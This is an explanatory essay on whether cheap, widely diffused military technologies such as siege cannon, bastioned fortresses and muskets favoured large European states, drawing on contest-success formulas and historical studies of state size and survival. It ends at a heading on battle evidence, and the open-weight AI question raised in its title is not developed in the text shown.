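# When widely available military technology favours the largest states, and whether freely available AI models could do the same

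## How a widely available weapon can favour the largest state

Military technologies tend to diffuse, meaning that they spread to many users until no single actor controls access to them. Rivals copy a weapon that works, merchants sell it, and soldiers who know how to use it change employers. Some weapons became available to almost everyone and still left power in fewer hands, even though a small state with the same gun as a large one has lost one of its disadvantages. A common explanation is that the weapon itself was relatively cheap, but using it well took fortresses, tax revenue, railways or shipyards that only large states could provide. The question now is whether the same could happen with open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable computers can download and run.

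Equal access to a military technology does not guarantee equal power. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly (Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). Prussia's lead came from organization, and other armies then adapted. Quantity can matter just as much. *Book Review*, a critical essay on Horowitz's main book, gives the example of the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army, which both have rifles but are not equally strong.

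A complement is something else that people need to make a technology effective. Cannon, for example, need powder, gunners, transport and money. When a weapon is cheap and common, the advantage passes to whoever has the complement that is still scarce, which is often a large state.

Economies of scale let a larger user get more effect for each unit spent. For example, a state with four times the money might get more than four times the fighting strength, perhaps because one railway network or staff college can serve a big army as easily as a small one. If the state only gets four times as many rifles for four times the money, there is no economy of scale.

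Writers also use "centralization" in two senses. Centralization between states means that power gathers in fewer or larger states. Centralization within a state means that the central government gains power at the expense of local lords, cities or citizens. A king who takes tax collection away from the nobility centralizes power within the kingdom, even if its borders never move. An empire that conquers its neighbours but leaves their local lords in charge centralizes power only between states. The same weapon may promote both kinds of centralization or only one.

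### Entry cost and returns to scale

Saying that a weapon "favours the big" can mean two things. The first is that it has a high entry cost, the minimum an actor must spend to use it effectively. Aircraft carriers are the usual example. Horowitz notes that their high unit cost restricts them to wealthy and powerful countries.

The other way a widely available weapon can favour the largest state is through returns to scale in use. The small state owns the weapon too, but it still loses because the larger state gets so much more out of owning a great many. Rifles have a very low entry cost, so if they ever favoured large states, it must have been because of what a mass of riflemen could do when a state had the money to keep them drilled, fed and supplied.

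A weapon can be cheap enough for everyone to acquire and still leave only the largest user likely to win. By contrast, nuclear weapons are very expensive to acquire, but even a rudimentary one is enormously powerful, so a state that has one may not need to match its rival's numbers.

Falling prices affect entry costs and disadvantages of scale differently. An entry cost is an amount of money, which a small state can afford if the weapon gets cheaper or the state gets richer. A disadvantage of scale depends on the size of the opponent, so if the opponent buys more whenever the price falls, the small state may be no better off.

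It is hard to tell from the historical record why a small state lacked a given weapon. The state may have been too poor to buy it, or may have been able to afford it but judged that a handful would make no difference against a much larger rival. Price lists alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### The contest formula

Economists who study conflict have a simple way to express returns to scale. For two sides with resources A and B, the chance p that side A wins is:

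p = A^λ / (A^λ + B^λ)

The exponent λ (lambda) stands for decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced a formula of this kind to study rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbyists spend money competing for a favour or a prize. The economist Jack Hirshleifer treated it as a general description of contests, including battles and lawsuits, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it the workhorse of their field in *Economics of Conflict* (2007). Gennaioli and Voth use it in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) to explain why strong states arose in early modern Europe. Most of these authors write the exponent as m, but Gennaioli and Voth write λ.

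Side A's odds of winning are (A/B)^λ, where λ sets how much an advantage in resources counts. Suppose side A has four times the resources of side B. At λ = 0.5 its odds are the square root of four, or 2 to 1, and it wins 67% of the time. At λ = 1 the odds are 4 to 1 and it wins 80% of the time. At λ = 2 they are 16 to 1 and it wins 94% of the time.

| Resource advantage | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
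|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

*Chance that the richer side wins.*

In the middle column, where λ = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, so a state with 80% of the resources wins 80% of the time. The gap between the two sides' chances is smaller than the gap in their resources when λ is below 1, and larger when λ is above 1. The richer side is more likely to win whenever λ is above zero, so the fact that large states usually win is not evidence of economies of scale.

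The same calculation can be reversed to find the richest opponent a state can face. A small state that will stay in the contest only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of winning can face an opponent up to sixteen times as rich at λ = 0.5, four times as rich at λ = 1, and only twice as rich at λ = 2. Rising decisiveness therefore raises the size a state needs to survive, even if the weapon costs no more than before. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reached a related conclusion about whole systems of rivals. A system of independent contestants with no authority above them can last only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed for survival. Otherwise it may give way to hierarchy, among other outcomes.

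Suppose λ = 1, the two sides have 4 units and 1 unit, and each must pay an entry cost of half a unit for foundries and training before its weapons are of any use. That leaves 3.5 units against 0.5, which raises the richer side's chance of winning from 80% to 87.5%. If both sides become ten times richer while the entry cost stays the same, the richer side's chance falls back to about 81%. The entry cost then hardly matters, but the richer side still has four times the resources.

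This follows from a general property of the formula. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, multiplying both sides' weapons by the same number leaves their chances unchanged. If the price of guns halves and both sides spend as much as before, each has twice as many guns but the same chances. On this model, cheap weapons help a small state only by getting it past an entry cost.

That result depends on the formula using the ratio of the two forces. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that uses the difference between them, in which side A's chance of winning is p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))), where k sets how much each extra unit counts. With k = 0.02 and 100 units against 25, the larger side wins 82% of the time. If cheaper weapons let both sides double their forces, the gap grows from 75 units to 150 and the larger side wins 95% of the time. In this version, cheaper weapons for everyone help the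 larger state. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited idealized battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference version suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Real wars mostly resemble the second description, so we should not assume that falling prices have a neutral effect.

λ also has no fixed value that anyone can look up. Economists often assume that it is no higher than 1 for mathematical convenience, since above 1 their models may have no stable solution or more than one. λ also combines several things. Gennaioli and Voth use a higher λ to represent both warfare that relies more on money and greater returns to scale. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Hao Jia in which a higher λ means that luck has less effect on who wins. In the equations of Frederick Lanchester, an early theorist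 of combat, the stronger force is certain to win. Hirshleifer shows that these equations correspond to an infinitely large λ.

Even a low λ can leave few states if wars are frequent and losers disappear. A state that must fight three separate wars of survival, each against an opponent four times as rich, has about a 4% chance of surviving all three at λ = 0.5 and a 0.8% chance at λ = 1. Consolidation over a long and violent century is therefore weaker evidence of a decisive technology than it appears.

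### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula leaves out skill, geography, alliances and the will to fight, each of which has saved small states. These factors can be added to the formula, with varying success.

Skill and geography are the simplest to handle. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, add a term ψ (psi) for an advantage such as better technology or favourable terrain. ψ is the favoured side's chance of winning if both sides had equal resources. A state outspent four to one needs a ψ of 0.67 at λ = 0.5, 0.80 at λ = 1 and 0.94 at λ = 2 to have an even chance of winning. Skill can therefore make up for size, but the advantage in skill has to be much larger when scale matters a lot. Defenders often have an advantage of this kind. They may also be content with a draw, which the basic formula rules out but some later versions allow.

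Alliances change A and B themselves. If a partner with 3 units joins the side with 1 unit, the contest becomes even whatever the value of λ. The formula can include more than two contestants, but it cannot predict who will side with whom, which may matter more to a small state than anything the formula can predict.

The most awkward omission is the will to fight. A and B are the resources that the two sides commit, which may be a small part of what they own, so a great power in a distant war that it cares little about can have fewer resources on the battlefield than its opponent. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, which uses the difference version, the prize is worth four times as much to one contestant as to the other, and the one that values it less commits nothing. States do sometimes submit without a fight, but the ratio version cannot produce that outcome, or a peace in which neither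 side arms.

For these reasons the formula is best used to clarify claims that a weapon favoured large states. It distinguishes cases where scale counted for more than before from cases where large states were simply large. It does not give the value of λ for the musket.

### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

The contest formula starts with both sides already armed. The best-known account of who adopts a new way of fighting is Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz uses "adoption capacity" to mean the money and organizational ability an actor needs to take up a military innovation. An innovation here is a major change in how armed forces fight, not just a new device, so an aircraft carrier counts only once a navy has learned to use it as a floating airfield.

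The financial half of the theory concerns what Horowitz calls financial intensity, which depends mainly on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses. Commercial demand spreads a technology faster. In Horowitz's example, the profits from shipping goods sped the building of dense railway networks around the world, which made it hard for any one country to keep a military lead in railways. Stealth aircraft technology, by contrast, has no civilian market, and few states can imitate it.

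The organizational half concerns organizational capital, the flexibility that lets a force change its recruitment, training and doctrine. Horowitz measures it by how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is. He expects a broader task and more spending on experiments to make adapting easier, and age to make it harder because rules and vested interests accumulate.

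An innovation that needs a lot of money or major reorganization should spread slowly and to fewer actors. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Innovations that require major reorganization give the first successful user a longer lead, and they can handicap the richest states, whose bureaucracies have the most to lose from change. States that do not adopt an innovation can look for a way to counter it, stay neutral or find a protector. Horowitz adds in his dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, that alliances become more attractive as the cost per unit rises.

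Horowitz tests this on four cases. Carrier warfare is costly and hard to organize. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first saw it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies made it a striking force in its own right. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Chavez's review of Horowitz's book. Nuclear weapons are costly but need comparatively little reorganization, and Horowitz argues that they traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and the rest. Battleships fall in the middle on both cost and organizational difficulty. Suicide bombing is cheap but organizationally demanding, and Horowitz finds that established groups such as the Provisional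 IRA held back while al-Qaeda adopted it.

*Book Review* argues that the theory defines organizational capacity so loosely that it risks being circular, with a state judged to have had the capacity because it succeeded. It also argues that the theory leaves out motive. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, presumably because it wanted them badly enough.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide bombing case and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz had used the age of 233 terrorist groups as a sign of their rigidity. He counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had dissolved earlier. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They may have formed with that tactic already in mind, in which case their youth would not explain why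 they adopted it. Once Gilli and Gilli accounted for how heavily mechanized each group's enemy was, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that his measure was sound and that mechanized armies had little to do with the targets of most suicide attacks. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), Gilli and Gilli stood by their result but accepted that organization affects the spread of military innovations in general.

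This dispute leaves the financial half of the theory largely unaffected, since suicide bombing is cheap for everyone and could hardly test it. The theory has a different limitation on the question of size. It only separates actors that adopt a technology from those that do not, so it puts a state with 10 battleships in the same category as a state with 40. The contest formula is needed to estimate what the extra 30 are worth.

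### Four questions to ask of each case

A weapon, the ability to make it and the knowledge of how to fight with it can spread at very different speeds. After the Second World War, more countries acquired aircraft carriers than learned carrier warfare. A state that can buy guns but cannot make them depends on its supplier and may lose access when a war begins.

Even when a weapon is widely available, something needed to make or use it may stay scarce, such as money, iron, trained officers, credit, or a government able to collect taxes. The shortage is much less of a barrier if a small state can borrow or hire what it lacks from a banker or an ally than if it needs a century to build it.

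The best evidence of how much extra scale helped (λ) comes from wars in which both sides had the weapon and one had far more of it. Victories over opponents who had none show the value of having the weapon at all, but provide little evidence about λ. The comparison also needs a baseline from before the weapon arrived, since larger states already tended to win wars.

The state that gains from a widely available weapon might be the largest, the richest, the best organized or merely the first to adopt it. These are often different states, and the first adopter's lead can vanish once others catch up. A central government may also gain power over its own nobles and cities in a war that changes no borders.

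## Siege cannon and bastioned fortresses in Europe, 1450–1600

In 1400 a European town with good walls could expect to outlast most besieging armies. By 1450 the best siege guns could break its walls in weeks. By about 1525 Italian engineers had designed a fortress that could resist those guns, but few towns could afford one. Many historians think this sequence helped large states absorb small ones, and it is probably the best-known case of a widely available weapon favouring large states.

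### How cannon defeated medieval walls

Medieval builders made town walls tall to keep out climbing soldiers and flying stones. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) explains that they also kept the walls thin, because extra stone was more useful for adding height than thickness. Sieges were common but usually failed against these walls, and most of the cities that fell did so because of a revolt inside.

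The first cannon did little to change this. They were small and cheap. In 1353 an English buyer could get one for a fifth of the price of a springald, an older type of siege engine, according to *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993). Gunners mostly fired over the walls at the houses behind them, and towns still held out until the food ran out. Rouen lasted nearly six months in 1418–19 despite the many large guns outside.

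Rogers dates the change to the 1420s and 1430s, after three decades of improvements in guns and powder. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrel from about the width of the ball to at least three times its width. The exploding powder then pushed the ball for longer, so it flew faster and hit much harder, since its energy rises with the square of its speed. Crews no longer had to seal the ball in place with wet mud and wait for it to dry, so they could fire more often. Before that, when one gunner managed three shots in a day, people thought he must be in league with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage to Rome. Powder makers learned to dry their powder in grains, which burned faster and whose ingredients did not separate during transport. Cheaper iron and more practised gunsmiths cut the price of cannon by about a third.

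Cannon made sieges much shorter. Harfleur held out against the English for over three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French after 17 days of bombardment in 1449. In 1451 French guns brought down much of the town wall at Blaye in five days. The French sieges were shorter partly because the French had far more artillery than the English.

Knowledge of gun-making spread widely. Bell founders already had most of the skills, and a directory that Mangini and Petroff use lists 422 makers in 129 European cities. But few rulers had the money for a full siege train, with its dozens of heavy guns and the powder, shot and transport they needed. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, lances and other traditional equipment. McGaha's *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe* recounts that Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with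 18,000 men and forty siege guns. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain used about 180 guns to take the Moorish strongholds of Granada in ten years.

Rogers argues that siege cannon helped large states in two ways. Local lords and small neighbours could no longer stay behind their walls until the attacker ran out of money, so they had to fight in the open, where the bigger army had the advantage. Each conquest also brought in revenue to pay for more guns. The French crown used its artillery to take control of regions such as Normandy and Brittany, which concentrated power within the kingdom as well as among states. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, calls the wider process more evolutionary than revolutionary.

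### The bastioned fortress and its cost

The new fortress became known as the trace italienne. Its builders lowered the wall to give enemy guns less to hit and thickened it, often with packed earth that absorbed the shot. A low wall is easier to storm, so they dug a wide ditch in front of it. They also replaced round towers, which left blind spots at the foot of the wall, with bastions. These were angled platforms that jutted out far enough for the guns on each to fire along the face of the next. Anyone who reached the wall came under fire from two sides, and cannon on the bastions kept the besiegers' own guns at a distance. Attackers went back to surrounding a town and starving it, which was slow and very expensive.

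In principle, bastioned fortresses helped small states, because a town that had one could hold off a much larger army, but they were expensive to build. According to McGaha, the Papal States planned eighteen of the new fortifications to protect Rome, but dropped the plan after learning that each would cost 44,000 ducats. All eighteen would have cost 792,000 ducats, or about two thirds of the yearly income of Venice, one of the richest states in Italy. Venice could have paid for one or two a year without much trouble, but a town with a twentieth of its income could not. A fortress also needed guns, a garrison and constant repairs, and artillery improved so quickly that some fortifications were out of date before builders had finished them.

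The republic of Siena started building new walls in 1553, when Florence threatened to attack. Mangini and Petroff write that the walls were ready before the Florentine army arrived, but that Siena had spent so much on them that it could not hire enough mercenaries to defend them. McGaha writes that the city could not afford to finish the walls. All three agree that Siena ran out of money. Florence annexed the republic.

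Antwerp, a rich trading city under Habsburg rule, successfully modernized its walls, starting in 1542. But the expense permanently strained the city's finances, and Mangini and Petroff report that this left it less able to defend itself in the religious conflicts of the 1560s.

### Why a territorial state could defend itself more cheaply

Mangini and Petroff argue that large states could defend their cities more cheaply with the same type of fortress, because they only had to fortify the cities along their borders, and these protected the ones inside. A city on its own needed a full set of walls.

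A hundred cities in a 10 by 10 grid need 100 fortresses if each city stands alone. If they form one state, only the 36 cities on the edge need fortresses, so each city's share of the cost is 0.36 of a fortress. A 20 by 20 grid has four times as many cities but needs only 76 fortresses, which lowers the share to 0.19. This is a true economy of scale, but real states save less because their borders are irregular and an enemy who breaks through finds the interior undefended.

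The saving also depends on attackers not marching past the border. Mangini and Petroff give two reasons why they rarely did. Invaders wanted to capture cities for their taxes and supplies, so a fortified border forced them to fight hard or go much further for an easier target. A border city could also shelter an army that would attack invaders from behind if they marched past.

A hundred independent cities could save just as much as a state by agreeing to share the cost of 36 fortresses, but each interior city would do better by not paying. If one drops out, the share of each of the other 99 rises only from 0.360 to 0.364 of a fortress, and the city that dropped out is still protected by the same fortresses. Border cities have no reason to build more than they need for themselves, and a rich interior city may prefer to spend its money on its own walls. Allies sometimes keep such bargains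 because they expect to need each other later, but a city that might be conquered next year has less reason to plan that far ahead. A ruler with the power to tax avoids this problem by making every city pay.

The history of city leagues gives this argument some support. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns, defeated Denmark in the late fourteenth century and seized Danish territory in Sweden, but later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, adds that the League could punish members who refused to contribute only by expelling them. The Swabian League in southern Germany raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385, but its forces needed the consent of about forty city commissioners to manoeuvre, which helped a smaller army defeat them at Döffingen in 1388.

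However, both leagues ran into these problems decades before cannon could reliably break walls, so their failures reflect a general weakness of leagues rather than the effects of gunpowder. The Hanseatic towns were also scattered along trade routes, with no common border to fortify. Mangini and Petroff's other examples are the Swiss Confederacy and the Dutch Republic, which were both badly coordinated. Protestant and Catholic members of the Swiss Confederacy fought each other in 1529 and 1531. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival The Hague from building walls and later suggested burning it down to keep the Spanish out. Both states still kept their independence until the 1790s, which suggests that a loose union could be enough to survive.

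### The evidence from more than 6,000 cities

Mangini and Petroff tested their theory with a map by the historian Heinz Stoob, which gives the type and approximate date of the walls of 6,378 fortified cities. The map covers the area from central France to the Polish-Russian border, but leaves out the British Isles and almost all of Italy, where the bastioned fortress began. They treated 1450 as the start of effective artillery.

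Mangini and Petroff first asked whether new walls moved towards the borders. For each city they divided the distance to the nearest border by the distance to the centre of its state, so a lower ratio means a city closer to the edge. The ratio was about 65% lower for walls built after 1450 than for earlier ones. Part of that drop may come from the method, because they took each city's lowest ratio at any time in the period, and borders moved more after 1450, so more cities were near one at some point. It is fairer to compare two kinds of wall that were both built after 1450. Cities with full bastions had a ratio about a third lower than cities with bulwarks, a simpler kind of earth-backed wall. France fits the theory well, since its later fortresses cluster along its eastern border. But many of those belong to the plan the engineer Vauban carried out for Louis XIV, more than a century after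 the trace italienne appeared.

Their most ingenious test concerns limestone, which builders used for both blocks and mortar. Stone was expensive to move, so if cities paid for their own walls, the ones near limestone should have built more of them. If a state was paying, it could put walls wherever it needed them. Before 1450, cities further from limestone were indeed less likely to build stone walls, and after 1450 the relationship disappeared. (The text of the paper gives the wrong sign for this change, but the table of results has the one the theory needs.)

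This evidence is weaker than it seems. Even before 1450, being a hundred times further from limestone lowered a city's chance of building stone walls by only about three percentage points. Far fewer cities built any stone walls after 1450, so there was less variation for distance from limestone to explain. The new fortresses also relied heavily on packed earth, so limestone might have mattered less regardless of who paid for them.

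The timing also raises doubts. In areas that built artillery-proof walls, more borders disappeared as states merged or conquered each other, but only after 1600. Mangini and Petroff attribute the delay to the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, the first war to threaten nearly every city in their data. That is plausible, but armies and taxes had also grown by then, and either could have had the same effect.

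These correlations fit the idea that states put their strongest walls at their borders. They cannot show that the cost of walls created large states, because a king who had conquered a province for other reasons would also fortify its new frontier. McGaha reports a similar objection from the historian Jeremy Black, who argues that political change came first and made military growth possible. A more direct test would check whether cities that could not afford the new walls lost their independence sooner than those that could, but Mangini and Petroff did not include city revenues. The paper was also still unpublished in June 2026, when Petroff listed it as a draft without a journal on *Historical Political Economy*, a web page of research papers.

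### Abramson's objection

Abramson's main point is that small states survived. He mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790, counting any territory that was free of foreign occupation, could collect taxes and had its own executive. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than modern Malta.

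Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had survived for a century, a larger state (at the 75th percentile for size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a smaller one (at the 25th). This pattern did not change noticeably when cannon and the new fortresses arrived, although it should have if they had made small states harder to defend.

Abramson's explanation is that money mattered more than territory. Before the French Revolution a rich city could buy guns and hire a professional army, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. He also finds that places where towns grew ended up with more states. To separate cause from effect, he used changes in how well the climate suited wheat, which affected how many townspeople a region could feed. Doubling the urban population of a 10,000-square-kilometre area added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a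 state. *Tilly Goes to Church* (Grzymala-Busse 2022) instead attributes the fragmentation to medieval popes, who worked to keep the Holy Roman Empire weak. Conflict with the papacy matches the pattern of divided authority more closely than wars between secular rulers do.

Mangini and Petroff reply that their theory allows for rich cities to survive on their own, since a city that could afford a trace italienne without help had no need to join a state. Large states were still vulnerable if they could not move money from the interior to the border.

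This reply works for Venice but not for most of the states in Abramson's data. He counts the prince-bishoprics, abbeys and minor lordships of the Holy Roman Empire, few of which could have paid for modern fortifications. Something else must have protected them. Perhaps it was the Empire itself or rivalry among their larger neighbours, or perhaps they were not worth conquering.

### Did war make European states larger?

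Abramson's survival figures count every way a state could end, including peacefully, such as through a marriage between two ruling families. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) separated wartime from peacetime disappearances by matching Abramson's borders with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. Large states were more likely than small ones to disappear in peacetime but less likely to in wartime. The paper's estimates imply that being at war made a state of 290 square kilometres about thirteen times as likely to disappear, while a state of 60,000 square kilometres faced almost no extra risk.

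They also measured how concentrated territory was, using the probability that two random points in Europe belonged to the same state. This probability rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, equivalent to going from about eleven equally sized states to about four. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215 over the same period. This is compatible with Abramson's findings, since Europe in 1790 had a few very large states and many tiny ones.

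The largest states grew in large part through war. Large states gained more territory than small ones, and the difference was much greater in wartime. Prussia grew mainly by conquest, but France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war in these three centuries, and the Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriages. The evidence on losses is more mixed. When Cederman and colleagues looked at states one at a time, they could not confirm that small states lost more land in war than large ones, although large states do have more to lose. In pairs of states, however, the larger one did tend to take land from the smaller in war.

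Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Europe Center's *What Counts as a State?* (2026), a summary of a talk by Grzymala-Busse, explains that Europe appears to consolidate if city-states are left out and looks permanently divided if they are included. Including Russia also makes states appear to grow. Russia strongly affects the concentration measure, which squares each state's share of the land, so a state with 40% of Europe would contribute 0.16 by itself. Russia took much of its new land from steppe khanates and nomads, far from the bastioned cities of Italy and the Low Countries.

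Cederman and colleagues make a good case that war favoured large states after 1490, but they do not show that cannon or fortresses were the reason. Their main analysis includes no data on cannon or fortresses, and it begins forty years after siege guns had proved effective. Large states may already have had the same advantage in 1300. Abramson's data go back far enough to check this, but his survival analysis does not separate conquests from marriages and inheritances. Comparing how often small states were eliminated by war before and after the 1440s would settle the question.

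## Muskets, standing armies and taxation in Europe, 1550–1800

Between 1550 and 1800, most guns became cheaper in western Europe, while war became far more expensive. Almost any government and many private citizens could buy muskets, but few governments could pay to maintain an army of a hundred thousand trained men.

### The falling price of guns

In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), the economic historian Philip Hoffman compared surviving prices of early cannon, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If gunmakers competed with each other and a gun's price fell faster than those costs, they must have been getting more efficient. Without competition, the collapse of a monopoly could also have lowered prices. Gunmakers mostly did compete. English village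 blacksmiths could make matchlocks, the most common early muskets, and the French supplier Maximilien Titon, who delivered some 600,000 flintlocks in the 1690s, bought them from small workshops.

The efficiency of English pistol makers grew by about 0.8% a year between 1556 and 1706, and that of French cannon makers by 0.6% a year between 1463 and 1785. In large industries before the Industrial Revolution, efficiency rarely grew by more than 0.1% a year. An earlier version of the study, Hoffman's *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest* (2006), gives prices relative to a skilled worker's wage. On that measure, English pistols became 64% cheaper in 150 years, and English muskets 37% cheaper between 1620 and 1678.

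The English musket trend rests on only seven prices, and the French musket trend, at 0.1% a year, is too small to distinguish from zero. However, Hoffman thinks these figures understate the progress, because the later French muskets were flintlocks, which were much easier to use than matchlocks. A soldier had to go through about 32 steps to fire a matchlock while holding a burning cord.

Infantry also fired much faster. Hoffman estimates that the average French infantryman fired one successful shot every five minutes around 1600 and two every minute by 1750. The flintlock accounts for only about 13% of this increase. The rest came from ramrods, paper cartridges and the bayonet, which allowed armies to replace pikemen with musketeers.

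### The rising cost of armies and navies

Cheaper guns did not make armies cheaper, partly because governments bought many more guns. France had about 40 handguns for every 100 infantrymen in 1620 and 100 by 1700. Even if French muskets had fallen in price as much as English ones, France would have spent over 50% more on guns for each infantryman, and it also had many more infantrymen.

| | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
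|---|---|---|---|
| England | 66 | 191 | 188 |
| France | 57 | 342 | 268 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Spain | 163 | 63 | 126 |
| Dutch Republic | – | 176 | 49 |
| Prussia | – | 37 | 181 |

*Soldiers and sailors in thousands, from Gennaioli and Voth.*

Spain's forces shrank, so the growth was not universal. The Dutch Republic, a small but rich state, had almost as many men under arms as England in 1700 but only about a quarter as many in 1780.

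These men also needed training. In 1594 the Dutch invented volley fire, in which one row of musketeers shoots while the rows behind reload. Other armies learned about it quickly and at almost no cost. A description was in print by 1603, books in several languages followed, and Dutch instructors taught it to allied states. But soldiers could only do it reliably after a lot of drill, so governments had to house and pay them every year, even in peacetime.

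Navies went through a similar change. England beat the Spanish Armada in 1588 with a fleet that included converted merchant ships. After 1650 the main naval powers kept large numbers of purpose-built warships ready, along with dockyards and stores. Gennaioli and Voth note that even the smaller ships of the eighteenth-century English navy cost more than the entire capital of the largest industrial companies.

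European governments typically spent 80% or more of their budgets on their armed forces. In wartime, military spending alone often exceeded tax revenue, and governments borrowed to cover the difference. The sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat Bernardino de Mendoza thought victory would go to "whoever possesses the last escudo". The cost of war may seem to have risen more than it did, because medieval lords had owed their rulers military service that never appeared in royal accounts. Gennaioli and Voth doubt that this explains much of the increase, given how much armies grew.

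Historians such as Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker call these changes the "military revolution". In Parker's version, siege guns, bastioned fortresses, volley fire and sailing ships armed with cannon appeared from the late fifteenth century and spread over the next two hundred years. Other historians see a longer process or several separate revolutions, starting with the archers and pikemen who displaced mounted knights in the fourteenth century. Hoffman finds that weapon prices fell over about four centuries, which fits a longer process better than a single break.

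### Bean and Tilly on war and the state

Economic historians were interested in military costs because they wanted to explain economic growth. Douglass North and Robert Thomas had argued that Europe could achieve sustained growth only because of institutions that the nation-state created. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, replied that a full account of growth must then explain the nation-state, and tried to do so by studying war.

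The best-known version of this idea comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly. He argues that rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to raise the money and men they needed for war, and that these institutions then allowed them to fight larger wars. "War makes states", he writes in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, which compares both activities to a protection racket. He concedes that the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name".

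War alone cannot easily explain the growth of strong states. The great powers of Europe were already at war in 95% of the years of the sixteenth century, and medieval Europe had been violent for centuries without producing strong central governments. War also affected states very differently, since Britain and Prussia became stronger while Poland disappeared. An expensive war may create a need for taxes, but people still have to agree to pay them. *Paying for War and Building States* gives a later example from outside Europe. After the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70), British merchants who had lent money to Argentina pleaded with it to reform its taxes, but a powerful group of ranchers, who were themselves in debt, refused.

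### Gennaioli and Voth's model

Gennaioli and Voth try to explain why war began to build states when it did and why it built only some of them. Their model has two rulers. At first, local nobles collect and keep all the taxes in their districts. They also tax trade too heavily, because each tries to gain revenue at the neighbours' expense. A ruler who takes over tax collection gains the revenue and can tax trade less heavily, so the economy grows.

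Nobles resist centralization, and the ruler has to crush them or buy them off. Rulers start with the districts that resist least, so each further district is harder to centralize. Centralization is easier in a united country than in one with strong regional lords or deep ethnic divisions. If two countries go to war, both rulers spend their current revenue on it, and the winner takes both countries' future revenue.

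Suppose that two equally united countries are certain to fight. In peacetime, an extra unit of revenue would be worth 2 to the ruler, who would collect it once in each of the model's two periods. In war, the first period's unit goes to the army, and the ruler has a 50% chance of keeping the second, which is worth 0.5. The extra money also improves the ruler's chance of winning the combined revenue, and this is worth λ/2. The total, 0.5 + λ/2, is more than 2 only if λ is above 3. At λ = 1, the extra unit is worth half as much as in peacetime, and both rulers raise half as much revenue. When λ is low, extra revenue does little to help a ruler win and is mainly something the ruler could lose.

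To study higher values of λ, Gennaioli and Voth use a simpler contest formula, in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the gap in revenue and λ is on a different scale. The table below applies their result to a case where war has a 50% chance of breaking out and centralization is 10% more expensive in the divided country.

| λ (straight-line version) | United country | Divided country |
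|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 104% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 125% | 115% |

*Revenue as a percentage of what the same ruler would raise if war were impossible.*

At low λ, the threat of war discourages both rulers from building a stronger state. At intermediate λ, the united country builds more than it would in peacetime, while the divided one builds less. At high λ, both build more, though the united country stays ahead.

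Gennaioli and Voth often describe divided states as dropping out of the competition, but in the table the divided ruler's revenue keeps rising with λ. It falls only if the divided country also gets much less fighting strength for its money, for example because it has a smaller army to equip.

In the model, the poorer ruler attacks when λ is low, because they have a fair chance of winning a much richer prize. When λ is high, the richer ruler attacks, and war moves territory from weak states to strong ones.

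In both versions, the deciding factor is how easily a ruler can raise money at home, which need not depend on the size of the country. After taking Silesia from Austria in 1740, Prussia more than doubled taxes there by suppressing the local assemblies and using salaried officials. Spain was much larger but never managed to tax its other regions as heavily as Castile. In Poland, the assembly of nobles could pass reforms only unanimously. A ruler can also reduce resistance by accepting limits on royal power, such as a parliament that gives local elites a say over the money. The central government may therefore gain power over the regions even as the king's own power shrinks.

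### The evidence from 374 battles

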